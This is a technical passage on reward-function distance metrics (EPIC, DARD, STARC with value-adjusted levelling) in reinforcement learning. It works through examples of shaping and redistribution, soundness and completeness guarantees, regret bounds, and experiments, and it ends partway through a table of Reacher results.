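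The theorem shows that such rewards fit the data, but not that an algorithm will choose one. If the dynamics change only slightly, such a reward also has to be extreme. The change in Z's expected value is at most the difference between its largest and smallest values for that state and action, multiplied by the largest change in the probability of any set of successor states. A bias towards rewards that vary little between successors therefore limits the error, but only if the true reward varies little too. If R_2 is the true reward and the algorithm chooses the base reward, the agent will keep taking action a after the change and lose 1 each time.

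### Simpler rewards and richer data

Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. Removing that dependence helps but does not make transfer safe. Of the two rewards at EPIC distance 0.49, the first gives −1 for action a in x and the second gives 1 for action b in x. They rank all policies alike in the original environment. Suppose that in y, action a now always leads to x and action b keeps the agent in y, while the actions in x still lead to either state at random. Under the first reward, always taking b is optimal, with a return of 0. Under the second, that policy leaves the agent stuck in y and has a return of 0.83, while taking a in y and b in x has a return of 3.21.

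These two rewards differ by averaged shaping, and the average uses the old dynamics. If Φ is the potential, the new environment leaves a difference of

γ(E_old[Φ(S')] − E_new[Φ(S')])

in the expected reward for each state and action, after we remove ordinary shaping. One potential controls all of these differences, so with 32 states and 4 actions, 32 numbers determine what happens at 128 state-action pairs. With rewards that depend on the successor state, by contrast, someone could choose all 128 differences separately.

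Another remedy is to learn from several environments, which Skalse and colleagues suggest could reduce the ambiguity. An observer who saw a Boltzmann-rational agent under both versions of the two-state dynamics could tell R_2 from the base reward, because an agent with reward R_2 would mostly take b in x after the change. But recovering a whole reward this way could take many environments. With 32 states and 4 actions, behaviour in one environment fixes 96 of the reward's 4,096 dimensions, and 4,064 must be fixed to leave only shaping undetermined. That requires at least 43 environments, even if no two provide overlapping information.

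Noisy comparisons of fragments are more useful for transfer because, with unlimited data, they determine the reward for every transition that is possible in training. That reward still applies if the probabilities of those transitions change. But if the new environment allows a transition that was impossible in training, the reward for that transition is undetermined.

Potential shaping has a similar weakness when the discount changes. Suppose a learned reward equals the base reward plus shaping for a discount of 0.8, with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 40. The agent now uses a discount of 0.9, in the environment where action a in x always leads to y. We can write the shaping as

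0.8Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − 0.1Φ(s').

The bracket does not affect the ranking of policies under the new discount, but the last term reduces the reward by 4 whenever the agent lands in y. Action a in x always leads there, while every other action does so half the time, so a in x loses 2 more reward on average than any other action. This turns its advantage of 1 into a disadvantage of 1 and reverses the ranking of all policies. EPIC's guarantees do not cover this case because they assume a fixed discount.

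### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues assume that the user knows the states, actions and discount, but may not know the dynamics or where the agent will start. Their example uses two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, the optimal policy for both rewards is to go along the middle row. Someone who trained an agent on each reward and watched the results could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

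If the agent may slip in the wrong direction, the optimal policies differ. Under Cliff, the agent should go along the top row when the risk is large enough, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from the cliff, where the penalty is 4. Ignoring what happens after a fall, this is worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds roughly 25%. In the deterministic grid, no optimal agent steps off the cliff. Slipping makes the agent take that step by accident, so the size of the penalty starts to matter.

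The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27. This is too large if we consider only the best policy in the deterministic grid, but it correctly reflects that the rewards could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The distance of 0.47 between the base reward and R_2 is justified for the same reason. A distance that used the original dynamics to remove redistribution would be 0 for this pair, even though a change to one action could reverse the ranking.

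### Can any distance guarantee a minimum regret?

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a large EPIC distance does not imply large regret, but argue that no reward distance could guarantee this in every environment. They describe an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, and say that all policies then have the same expected return.

As stated, this is true only if the reward does not depend on the action. The two-state environment also moves the agent at random, yet expected returns under the base reward range from 0 to 2.5. For some pairs of rewards, regret is large in every environment. For example, if one reward gives 1 for action a in every state and the other gives −1, optimising the second loses all the return available under the first.

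The argument does work for rewards that depend only on where the agent lands. For example, one reward might give 1 for landing in x and the other −1. If the agent can choose where to go, optimising the wrong reward produces the worst possible policy. If its actions don't affect where it lands, all policies tie under both rewards and the regret is zero. A distance that does not use the dynamics assigns this pair the same number in both environments. A positive number overstates the regret in the second environment, and zero understates it in the first.

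So a distance for unknown dynamics has to be too large in some environments, but this does not justify every large EPIC distance. A fairer test is whether the rewards disagree in at least one environment.

### Moving the wall in Point Maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC distances measured in one version of Point Maze predict how well agents do in another. They moved the wall so that a policy trained in the original maze would run into it, then trained new policies in each maze on the same rewards. Two of the rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. One depended only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action.

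The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000. They were computed with the mixture of expert and random coverage from the original maze. The returns are measured with the true reward and averaged over nine training runs.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
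| Network fitted to preferences | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes, but they do not predict smaller differences. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference-based reward did better than those trained on the true reward. Training is imperfect, so even training on the true reward does not always produce the highest return.

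The AIRL results show why observing an existing policy is not enough to judge a learned reward. The policies AIRL learned alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished rewards performed very poorly in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policies made, but not on those a new policy makes while learning.

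For the same reason, this is weak evidence about changes of environment. Every reward that failed after the wall moved had already failed with a new policy in the original maze, so retraining there would have exposed the problem. The experiment has no pair of rewards that, like Path and Cliff, work equally well in one environment but differently in another.

### Why only shaping is safe to add to every reward

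Ng and colleagues' theorem that only potential shaping is safe to add to every reward in every environment seems to justify EPIC's decision to ignore only shaping and scaling. However, their proof allows an environment in which the agent can move directly between any two states, and designers usually know that some of these moves are impossible. In a grid, for example, they may not know where the walls are or how often the agent slips, but they know that it cannot jump between distant cells.

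*Calculus on MDPs* proves that shaping is still the only safe term in many such cases. The proof requires the list of transitions that might be possible to have what the paper calls distinguishing actions: if the agent might go from s to either of two states, there must be two different actions, one that could take it to each. In a 10 × 10 grid where any of the four actions might move the agent to any neighbouring cell or leave it in place, the list meets this condition with 1,840 transitions, while Ng and colleagues' version requires 40,000.

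The proof constructs the potential in four steps:

1. Suppose a term F(s,a,s') is safe to add to every reward, and add it to a reward of 0. All policies tied before, so they must still tie. F therefore adds the same constant to every policy's expected return.
2. F cannot depend on the action. Otherwise two actions could lead from s to the same s' with different values of F. In an environment where both certainly lead to s', some policies would then earn more than others.
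3. Any two infinite trajectories from the same state must have the same discounted total of F. Distinguishing actions allow us to choose dynamics under which the agent can follow either trajectory with certainty. This may require replacing some actions, but by step 2 that does not change the totals.
4. Let G(s) be the common total from s. Then G(s) = F(s,a,s') + γG(s'), so F is potential shaping with Φ = −G.

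By Step 1, a term that preserves the best policies for every reward adds the same constant to every policy's J, so it also preserves the whole ordering of policies.

The theorem is strong largely because it requires F to be safe for every reward, not because the dynamics are uncertain. Even if each action in the grid has one known outcome, the distinguishing-actions condition still holds, so on the possible transitions, shaping is the only term that is safe to add to every reward. But for a given reward in that grid, the previous section's method can produce many other changes that preserve the best policies.

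A distance compares two given rewards, so their difference does not have to be safe for any others.

### A pair that agrees under all dynamics

The earlier example was a pair of rewards that rank policies the same way under all dynamics. The first reward gives 1 or 0.5 for taking action a in state x, depending on the next state, and the second swaps these two values. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues use the same pair with a small positive number ε in place of 0.5.

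Let q again be the probability that action a in x leads back to x, where the first reward pays 1. The expected payments for the action are

r1 = q + ε(1 − q) and r2 = εq + (1 − q).

The second reward's returns equal the first's multiplied by r2/r1, which is always positive but depends on the dynamics. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.1 if the action always leads to x, 1 if x and y are equally likely, and 10 if the action always leads to y.

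With uniform distributions and a discount of 0.8, the average reward for leaving x is 0.275 under both rewards, so EPIC applies the same shaping to each. Over the eight transitions, the products of the two canonical forms add up to −0.0057 and their squares to 1.0023 and 0.6063. This gives

ρ = −0.0057 / √(1.0023 × 0.6063) = −0.007,

and the EPIC distance is √(1.007/2) = 0.71. Two rewards that agree in every environment are therefore as far apart as two uncorrelated ones. With ε = 0.5 the distance is 0.37, and as ε approaches zero it rises to 0.78.

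This answers the part of Gleave and colleagues' defence that relies on unseen environments. No possible change of dynamics would make these rewards disagree, so the distance of 0.71 cannot indicate that they would disagree in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that EPIC gives no lower bound on worst-case regret, even when the worst case covers all environments.

The size of the EPIC distance also doesn't show which differences could become dangerous. For example, suppose a reward gives 0.1 if action a in x leads back to x and 1.9 if it leads to y. Both values are positive, so this reward produces the same ranking as the base reward under all dynamics. R_2 reverses that ranking when action a always leads to y, yet both rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.47 from the base reward, to two decimal places.

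Pairs that agree under all dynamics are a special case, however. The STARC pair agrees because both rewards are nonzero for only one action in one state. Suppose both also gave 0.5 for action b in x. In an environment where both actions kept the agent in x, a would be better under the first reward, by 1 to 0.5, and b would be better under the second, by 0.5 to 0.1. The two rewards would then disagree about which action is best because they give different amounts for landing in x and y, and a distance for unknown dynamics should detect that difference.

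If the user knows where the agent will be deployed, the distance only has to cover that environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC metrics with the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be evaluated, not those of the training environment. Some of these metrics can be computed from sampled transitions, without knowing the transition probabilities. The base reward and R_2 would appear equivalent on samples from the original environment but opposite on samples from the changed one.

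## How the remaining differences make a distance too large or too small

People usually report the distance between a learned reward and the true one to estimate how much reward an agent could lose. But the distance may be large when the agent would lose nothing, or small when the agent would lose everything. Skalse and colleagues define two guarantees that rule out these errors.

### Soundness and completeness

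Let R1 be the true reward and R2 the learned one, with expected returns J1 and J2. Suppose training on R2 moves an agent from policy π1 to a policy π2 with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). The agent's true expected return then falls by J1(π1) − J1(π2). This loss is at most max J1 − min J1, the difference in true expected return between the best and worst policies under R1.

A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

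J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1,R2).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1,R2).

U and L may depend on the environment, but not on the rewards or policies. Completeness also requires d to be 0 when all policies tie under both rewards. Without this condition, d could take any value in that case, because both sides of the inequality would be 0.

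Let w be the largest share of the range that the agent could lose. When the range is not zero, the two guarantees together mean that L·d ≤ w ≤ U·d. For the even and uneven rewards, w is 82% or 45%, depending on which is true, but the EPIC distance is 0.39 either way, so L and U have to be loose enough to cover both values of w.

### Equivalent rewards that look different

EPIC is not complete, because redistribution can make the EPIC distance between two rewards positive even when they rank all policies the same way. When the rankings match, an agent that moves up one never moves down the other, so w is 0, and completeness would require the distance to be 0 too.

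The remaining differences can bring the EPIC distance close to its maximum of 1. The reward function R_10 gives 11 if action a in state x leads back to x and −9 if it leads to state y, while R_−10 gives −9 and 11, respectively. The two reward functions rank policies identically, but their EPIC distance is 0.997.

### Opposite rewards that look alike

Redistribution can also hide a disagreement between two rewards. The base reward R_0 and its negative are at distance 1. To redistribute both in the same way, we add 10 if action a in x leads back to x and subtract 10 if it leads to y. The first reward becomes R_10, which gives 11 or −9, and the second gives 9 or −11. Their averages are still 1 and −1, so the expected returns are 2.5p and −2.5p, and the best policies under one are the worst under the other.

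The EPIC distance between them is only 0.08. To see why, replace 10 with any number k, and let h again be 1 when action a in x leads to x, −1 when it leads to y, and 0 otherwise. The canonical forms are C(R_0) + kh and −C(R_0) + kh. The sums from the earlier calculation give:

- The products of the two forms add up to 2k² − 1.32.
- The squares of the first add up to 2k² + 0.8k + 1.32.
- The squares of the second add up to 2k² − 0.8k + 1.32.

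The correlation is therefore

ρ(k) = (2k² − 1.32) / √((2k² + 1.32)² − 0.64k²).

At k = 10, the correlation is 198.68/201.16 = 0.988, and the distance is √(0.012/2) = 0.08. For large k, the distance is about 0.79/k, so it approaches zero as k grows. DARD gives the same result because it has the same canonical form here.

The correlation is high because both rewards contain the same swing of 20 between landing in x and landing in y. The agent can't influence where it lands, so this swing doesn't affect its choices. Only the difference of 2 between the averages matters, and it is small compared with the swing. An ordinary learning algorithm could make this mistake, because if the true reward is 11 or −9, an error of 2 on each outcome is enough to reverse the ranking.

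### Why no distance of this type is sound

The example shows that EPIC is not sound in the two-state environment. Switching from the best policy to the worst loses the whole range, so w is 1 and U must be at least 1/d. This lower bound is 13 at k = 10 and 127 at k = 100, and it grows without limit as k increases.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every "EPIC-like" distance. Such a distance uses a linear canonicalisation that removes shaping and nothing else, divides the canonical form by its size under some norm n, and then compares the results with a metric that stays within constant factors of a norm. The argument works for any dynamics, provided there are at least two states and two actions:

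1. Take a canonical reward R of size 1 that does not rank all policies equally. R and −R rank policies in opposite orders, so w is 1.
2. Multiply both by a small positive number ε. The rankings stay the same.
3. Take the canonical form X of any nonzero redistribution. X is not zero, because no nonzero redistribution is shaping. Adding a multiple of X to a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies.
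4. Choose positive multiples α and β so that εR + αX and −εR + βX both have size 1. The division by size then leaves them alone.

These two rewards differ by 2εR + (α − β)X. The first term has size 2ε. The second has size at most 2ε, because αX and βX each have size between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The difference therefore has size at most 4ε, which approaches 0 as ε does, while w remains 1.

In the two-state example, 1/k plays the role of ε. Under deterministic dynamics, the shared redistribution consists entirely of rewards on impossible transitions.

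### EPIC's bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues nevertheless proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If π1 is optimal for R1 and π2 is optimal for R2, then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K‖R1‖₂ (1 − γ)⁻¹ D(R1,R2).

Here D is the EPIC distance, γ is the discount factor, and ‖R1‖₂ is the root mean square of R1 over the coverage distribution. K is large enough that, at every time step, the probability of any transition under either optimal policy is at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution.

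The factor of 16 comes from three steps:

1. Divide each canonical form by its root mean square. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the results, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D.
2. For either optimal policy, the returns under these two standardised rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times that average. Choosing the wrong policy can involve two such errors, because the learned reward may overrate the policy it favours and underrate the better one. The regret under the standardised reward is therefore at most 4KD/(1 − γ).
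3. To return to the original scale, multiply by the root mean square of C(R1). The canonical form adds four terms, none with a root mean square above ‖R1‖₂, so this contributes at most 4‖R1‖₂.

Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), with a single constant for all dynamics and starting distributions. The result has almost the same form as soundness, but with ‖R1‖₂ in place of max J1 − min J1.

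In the two-state example, an optimal policy makes any particular transition with probability at most 1/4, and uniform coverage assigns it probability 1/8, so K is 2. The bound is then 160 · ‖R1‖₂ · D.

| k | First reward, landing in x / y | Second reward | EPIC distance | ‖R1‖₂ | Bound on regret | Actual regret | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 | −1 / −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
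| 1 | 2 / 0 | 0 / −2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 71 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11 / −9 | 9 / −11 | 0.08 | 5.0 | 63 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 101 / −99 | 99 / −101 | 0.008 | 50 | 63 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

As k grows, the distance shrinks at the same rate as ‖R1‖₂ grows, so the bound levels off at about 63. The bound holds in every row but is uninformative, since no policy can lose more than 2.5. For the bound to fall below 2.5, a learned reward would have to be within 0.03 of the base reward, or within 0.003 of R_10.

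‖R1‖₂ also depends on shaping. Shaping the base reward with Φ(x) = 5 and Φ(y) = 0 raises ‖R1‖₂ from 0.5 to 3.0, which makes the bound six times larger, although the regret and the EPIC distance stay the same. Using the root mean square of C(R1) directly in the third step removes this dependence and lowers the bound at k = 10 from 63 to 16. The bound is still more than six times the range because C(R1) includes the redistribution.

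### What to compare the loss with

Skalse and colleagues argue for judging a loss against the range of reward available to the agent. A loss of 2.5 means little on its own, because multiplying the reward by 100 would turn it into 250. An agent that loses almost everything it could have gained has failed seriously, even if ‖R1‖₂ is far larger than the loss.

This is the right comparison for choosing between learned rewards for a known environment, but it has drawbacks elsewhere. The range depends on the dynamics, and computing it exactly means finding the best and worst policies. The comparison also treats the worst policy as a complete failure even when the range is tiny. If the reward is a sum of money and the agent has almost no control over the outcome, even the worst policy may lose too little to matter. An absolute bound is more useful in that case, provided the units of the reward are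 meaningful.

‖R1‖₂ does not depend on the dynamics, so it suits comparisons for unseen environments. For example, suppose that for the opposite pair at k = 10, action a in x leads to x with probability q instead of 1/2. The average rewards for the action are then 20q − 9 and 20q − 11, which have different signs only if q is between 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that interval, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A distance of 0.08 therefore describes the pair fairly for most values of q, but it is badly wrong for the original environment, where q = 1/2.

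### Reading a reported distance

A reward model with a lower EPIC distance from the true reward can produce a worse agent, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower distance as a sign of a better model. Suppose the true reward is R_10. The base reward ranks policies correctly but is 0.58 away, while the reward that gives 9 or −11 is only 0.08 away. Choosing the closer reward produces an agent that always avoids action a in x and earns 0 instead of 2.5.

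How small a distance must be to rule out such a reversal depends on the true reward. In the two-state environment, averaging a canonical form over the landing states removes everything that has no effect on the policy ordering. Let v be the share of the form's mean square that this removes. A reward with the opposite ordering has a canonical form equal to a negative multiple of the true one plus some redistribution. By making the multiple small and choosing the redistribution well, we can bring its correlation with the true form close to √v, but never up to it. Every reward with the opposite ordering is therefore more than

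√((1 − √v) / 2)

away. For the base reward, v is 24% and the threshold is 0.50. For R_10, v is 99.5% and the threshold is 0.035. A distance of 0.08 from the base reward rules out the opposite ranking, but the same distance from R_10 does not.

This also affects two of Gleave and colleagues' suggestions for using EPIC. When there is no true reward to compare with, they propose grouping learned rewards by distance, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. They also suggest that the regret bound might let researchers study one reward in a cluster and draw conclusions about the others. But a large component shared by all the rewards could place them in the same cluster even if they lead to different behavior. If one learning method produced all the rewards, its biases could create this component.

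Opposite rewards at a small distance are an extreme case, and EPIC is often informative in practice. Across randomly generated environments, Skalse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.78 between EPIC distance and the regret of optimal policies. But one can't tell from the distance alone whether a particular pair of rewards is an exception.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that, in a 10 × 10 grid, the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward started to rise after 400,000 training steps. Yet training did not seem to significantly affect how often new agents failed when they learned from the finished rewards. The extra distance may come from harmless differences or from real errors that these agents never encountered.

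*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Because both the CLIP reward and the true reward depend only on the state a transition ends in, the average reward for leaving a state is the same for every state. Canonicalisation therefore only subtracts a constant, and the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. If the CLIP score also varied with something the robot can't affect, such as the lighting in the room, that variation could increase the distance without changing the best policy.

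### EPIC as a training objective

These errors matter more when an algorithm searches for a reward with a low EPIC distance, because a candidate whose distance is too small is more likely to be chosen. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, believed they were the first to use EPIC in this way. Their agent first learns skills without being given a task. Each skill has a code z, and a discriminator network scores how well a transition fits each code. This score is the skill's reward. For a new task with a known reward, the method chooses the z whose reward has the lowest EPIC distance from the task reward, without trying any skills in the environment.

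Adeniji and colleagues reason that if this distance is small and the skill is nearly optimal for its own reward, the skill's policy approaches the best one for the task. This holds in the limit because ‖R1‖₂ and the range are constants for a fixed task, so regret goes to 0 as the distance does. But the method can only choose from the skills the agent has learned, and the smallest available distance may be well above 0. If the task reward were R_10 and the only two skills had the base reward and the reward of 9 or −11, the method would choose the second and get the worst possible policy.

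Nothing like this happened in their experiments. On a simulated robot arm, they compared choosing skills by EPIC with choosing them by running them in the environment, using the same search procedure for both. Before any further training, the skills chosen by EPIC scored 96 at reaching a target and 80 at pushing a block, compared with 88 and 75 for those chosen by running them. In a simpler task where a point moves on a plane, skills with a low EPIC distance reached the goal, and those with the highest distance moved directly away from it. These tasks favour EPIC because their rewards depend mainly on positions that the agent controls, so they are unlikely to have a large component that the agent can't affect.

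The sampling leaves more room for error because states and next states are usually drawn independently from the whole workspace, so many of the sampled pairs are jumps that the robot could not make in one step. The distance therefore partly measures whether the rewards agree on impossible transitions. Sampling the states used for the averages close to the states being compared made little difference, with scores of about 21 against 20. Restricting the compared states to a small range gave much worse scores, of 6 or less.

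Very sparse rewards caused a different problem by making the distances largely uninformative. When the task rewarded the agent only within 0.03 of the goal, on a plane scaled to 1 × 1, the rewarded area covered less than 0.3% of the plane, so few samples contained any information about the task. Widening the radius to 0.07 produced distances that the search could use.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) adds an EPIC-based term to the training of several rewards and proves a bound on regret. The proof relies on the version of Gleave and colleagues' theorem for continuous states and actions. In that setting, every transition an optimal policy makes may have probability zero under the coverage distribution, so no finite K would work. This version of the theorem instead assumes that rewards can't change too abruptly between similar transitions,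 and adds a term for how far the coverage distribution is from the transitions the optimal policies make. That term does not shrink when training reduces the EPIC distance. The bound also keeps the factor ‖R1‖₂, so lowering the distance by a given amount guarantees less, as a share of the attainable reward, when much of the task reward is beyond the agent's control.

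## Distances that also remove redistribution

Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC metrics (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) to remove redistribution as well as shaping before measuring a distance. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Apply a canonicalisation c to both rewards. It must be linear, change a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by these operations.
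2. Divide each canonical form by its size under some norm, which removes scaling. If the form is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the results, using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

EPIC follows the same steps, but its canonicalisation removes only shaping. In the two-state environment, EPIC's canonical forms vary in six dimensions, while STARC's vary only in the two that determine the policy ordering.

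The user can choose the canonicalisation, norm and metric. Two common norms are L1, the sum of the absolute values, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squares. Skalse and Abate normalise with L2 and take half the L2 distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1, as with EPIC. If θ is the angle between two nonzero canonical forms, this distance is sin(θ/2).

### Value-adjusted levelling

One canonicalisation needs only a fixed policy π. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π and receives R. Then

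c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where S' is drawn from the environment's own dynamics. Skalse and colleagues call this value-adjusted levelling, or VAL.

The expectation replaces R(s,a,s') with its average over the successor states, so the canonical form does not depend on s'. This removes redistribution, because redistribution changes neither that average nor V^π.

The other two terms remove shaping. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the three terms change as follows:

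- E[R(s,a,S')] changes by γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).
- −V^π(s) changes by Φ(s).
- γE[V^π(S')] changes by −γE[Φ(S')].

These changes add up to zero, leaving Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

In the two-state environment, let π choose actions uniformly at random. Under the base reward, V^π is 1.5 in x and 1 in y. The canonical form is 0.5 for action a in x, −0.5 for action b in x, and 0 for both actions in y. Every R_k has the same canonical form, because k does not affect the average reward.

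In a 2025 summary of the paper, Joar Skalse stresses that we must canonicalise all rewards with the same policy π. If we canonicalise the base reward once with the random policy and once with the policy that always takes b, the two forms are 0.38 apart. Changing π for both rewards can change the size of a positive distance, but it never makes a positive distance zero or a zero distance positive.

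To compute VAL from samples, we can run π and estimate V^π, for example by training a neural network on the transitions, then sample successors to estimate the expectation. Skalse and colleagues add that V^π could be computed in a different environment where the calculation is easy. This still removes shaping, but it may no longer remove redistribution. Suppose we compute V^π in the environment where action a in x always leads to y, and use the original dynamics for everything else. The base reward and R_2 are then 0.44 apart, although they are equivalent in the original environment. We therefore have to compute V^π under the dynamics for which we want to compare the rewards.

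Another option, the minimal canonicalisation, picks the smallest reward under a given norm among those that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. For the L2 norm, it is an orthogonal projection. It gives tighter bounds on regret and is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments. In the two-state environment, it happens to equal VAL with the random policy.

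### The running examples again

The table compares EPIC with the L2 version of STARC, using VAL and the random policy. The last column gives w, the largest share of the return range that the agent could lose.

| Pair of rewards | EPIC | STARC | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward and its redistribution R_1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair with 1 and ε swapped, ε = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
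| Three-state cycle, rewards only on impossible transitions | 0.87 | 0 | Nothing to lose |
| Disguised opposites: 11 or −9, and 9 or −11 | 0.08 | 1 | 100% |
| Even and uneven rewards, same best policy | 0.39 | 0.34 | 45% or 82% |

In the cycle, every possible transition has a reward of 0, so both canonical forms are zero and the second step does not change them. For the disguised opposites, averaging removes the variation they share, leaving 0.5 and −0.5 under one reward and −0.5 and 0.5 under the other.

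The even and uneven rewards remain a nonzero distance apart because they rank the imperfect policies differently. Their canonical forms are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 5, −5), where the first two entries are for a and b in x and the last two are for a and b in y. The angle between these vectors is 39°, which gives a distance of 0.34.

A measure that depends only on the best action would give this pair a distance of 0. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines one, the best-response distance, which sums the true reward lost by taking the action that is best under each estimate. The paper also uses stricter measures that require more of the reward to match.

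### Why the guarantees hold

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete: the distance limits how much an agent can lose, and a positive distance guarantees that some loss is possible. The proof of soundness has three steps:

1. If two standardised rewards are a distance d apart, the returns they give any one policy differ by at most Kd, for some constant K.
2. A change of policy that the learned reward approves of can therefore lose at most 2Kd under the standardised true reward.
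3. To return to the original scale, multiply by the size of c(R1). The range of returns, max J1 − min J1, is also a norm on canonical forms. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so this size is at most a constant times the range.

The last step fails for EPIC. Redistributing a reward of zero can produce a reward with an arbitrarily large EPIC canonical form, even though every policy still has a return of 0. The range of returns is therefore 0, so no constant multiple of it can bound the size of the canonical form.

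To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues use the geometry of occupancy measures. If two rewards rank policies differently, their returns increase in different directions across the set of these measures. The set contains two policies, a fixed distance apart, that have the same return under the learned reward but different returns under the true reward. The difference in true return grows with the angle between the two directions, and a large STARC distance requires a large angle.

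In the two-state environment, we can calculate the constants. A policy is a point in a square, given by its probabilities of taking a in x and in y, and both returns are linear functions on that square. The largest possible loss w then satisfies

d ≤ w ≤ 2.62d

for any true reward that does not rank all policies equally. Exact opposites reach the lower bound, with w and d both equal to 1. The upper bound is almost exact when the base reward is true and the even reward is the learned one. Their distance is 0.38, but an agent can switch from taking a only in x to taking a only in y, which is a tie under the even reward, and lose everything under the base reward. A STARC distance of 0.38 can thus be compatible with a total loss, even in a very small environment.

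Any two distances that are sound and complete are equivalent up to constant factors. If d1 has lower constant L and d2 has upper constant U, then L·d1 ≤ w ≤ U·d2, so d1 is at most U/L times d2. The same argument works with d1 and d2 swapped. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. Their conclusion holds for which pairs count as equivalent and whether a guarantee exists, but some STARC metrics could still predict regret better than others because their constants can differ.

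### Random environments

To test this, Skalse and colleagues generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each action led to about five of the states with appreciable probability. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how well 223 distances correlated with regret. They defined regret as the loss from optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, averaged over the two cases where one reward or the other is the true one.

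The table gives the correlations for five treatments of the rewards, using the same norm to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance between them. A weighted norm multiplies each transition's contribution by its probability under the dynamics.

| Treatment before normalising | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
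| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging over successors | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of redistribution, because both use V^π to remove shaping but only VAL averages over the successors. With the L2 norm, averaging raises the correlation from 0.782 to 0.856. VAL also beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

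Most of this advantage disappears with weighted norms. The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, came from VAL without averaging, normalised with L1 and compared with weighted L1. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weights themselves remove much of the redistribution. The weights exclude impossible transitions, which make up about five-sixths of all triples here, and reduce the influence of very unlikely ones.

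However, weights can't replace averaging when several successors are likely. In the two-state environment, all eight transitions are equally probable given the state and action, so weighting has no effect. VAL without averaging gives the same canonical form as EPIC there, and the distance between the base reward and R_10 stays at 0.58.

VAL is also less sensitive to the choice of norm. With normalisation, its correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, while those for EPIC's canonical form ranged from 0.052 to 0.830. The worst combinations normalise with a weighted norm and then measure distance with an unweighted one, so the possible transitions set the scale but most of the transitions compared are impossible. VAL avoids this problem because its values don't depend on the successor state.

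Skalse and colleagues' choice of pairs probably helped EPIC. Two random rewards are nearly always close to uncorrelated, so to get a wider variety of distances they compared each first reward with 16 evenly spaced points on the way to a second. Along this path, the part of the reward that affects behaviour changes together with the part that doesn't, so a distance that mostly measures redistribution can still rise with regret. Disguised opposites, where the two parts change very differently, would be rare in this sample.

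### Sampling in Reacher

In the second experiment, Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances by sampling in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where states and actions are continuous. They compared the true reward with four others. They did not halve the L2 distance, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and uncorrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
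|---|---|
| Shaped true reward | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker attraction to a second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
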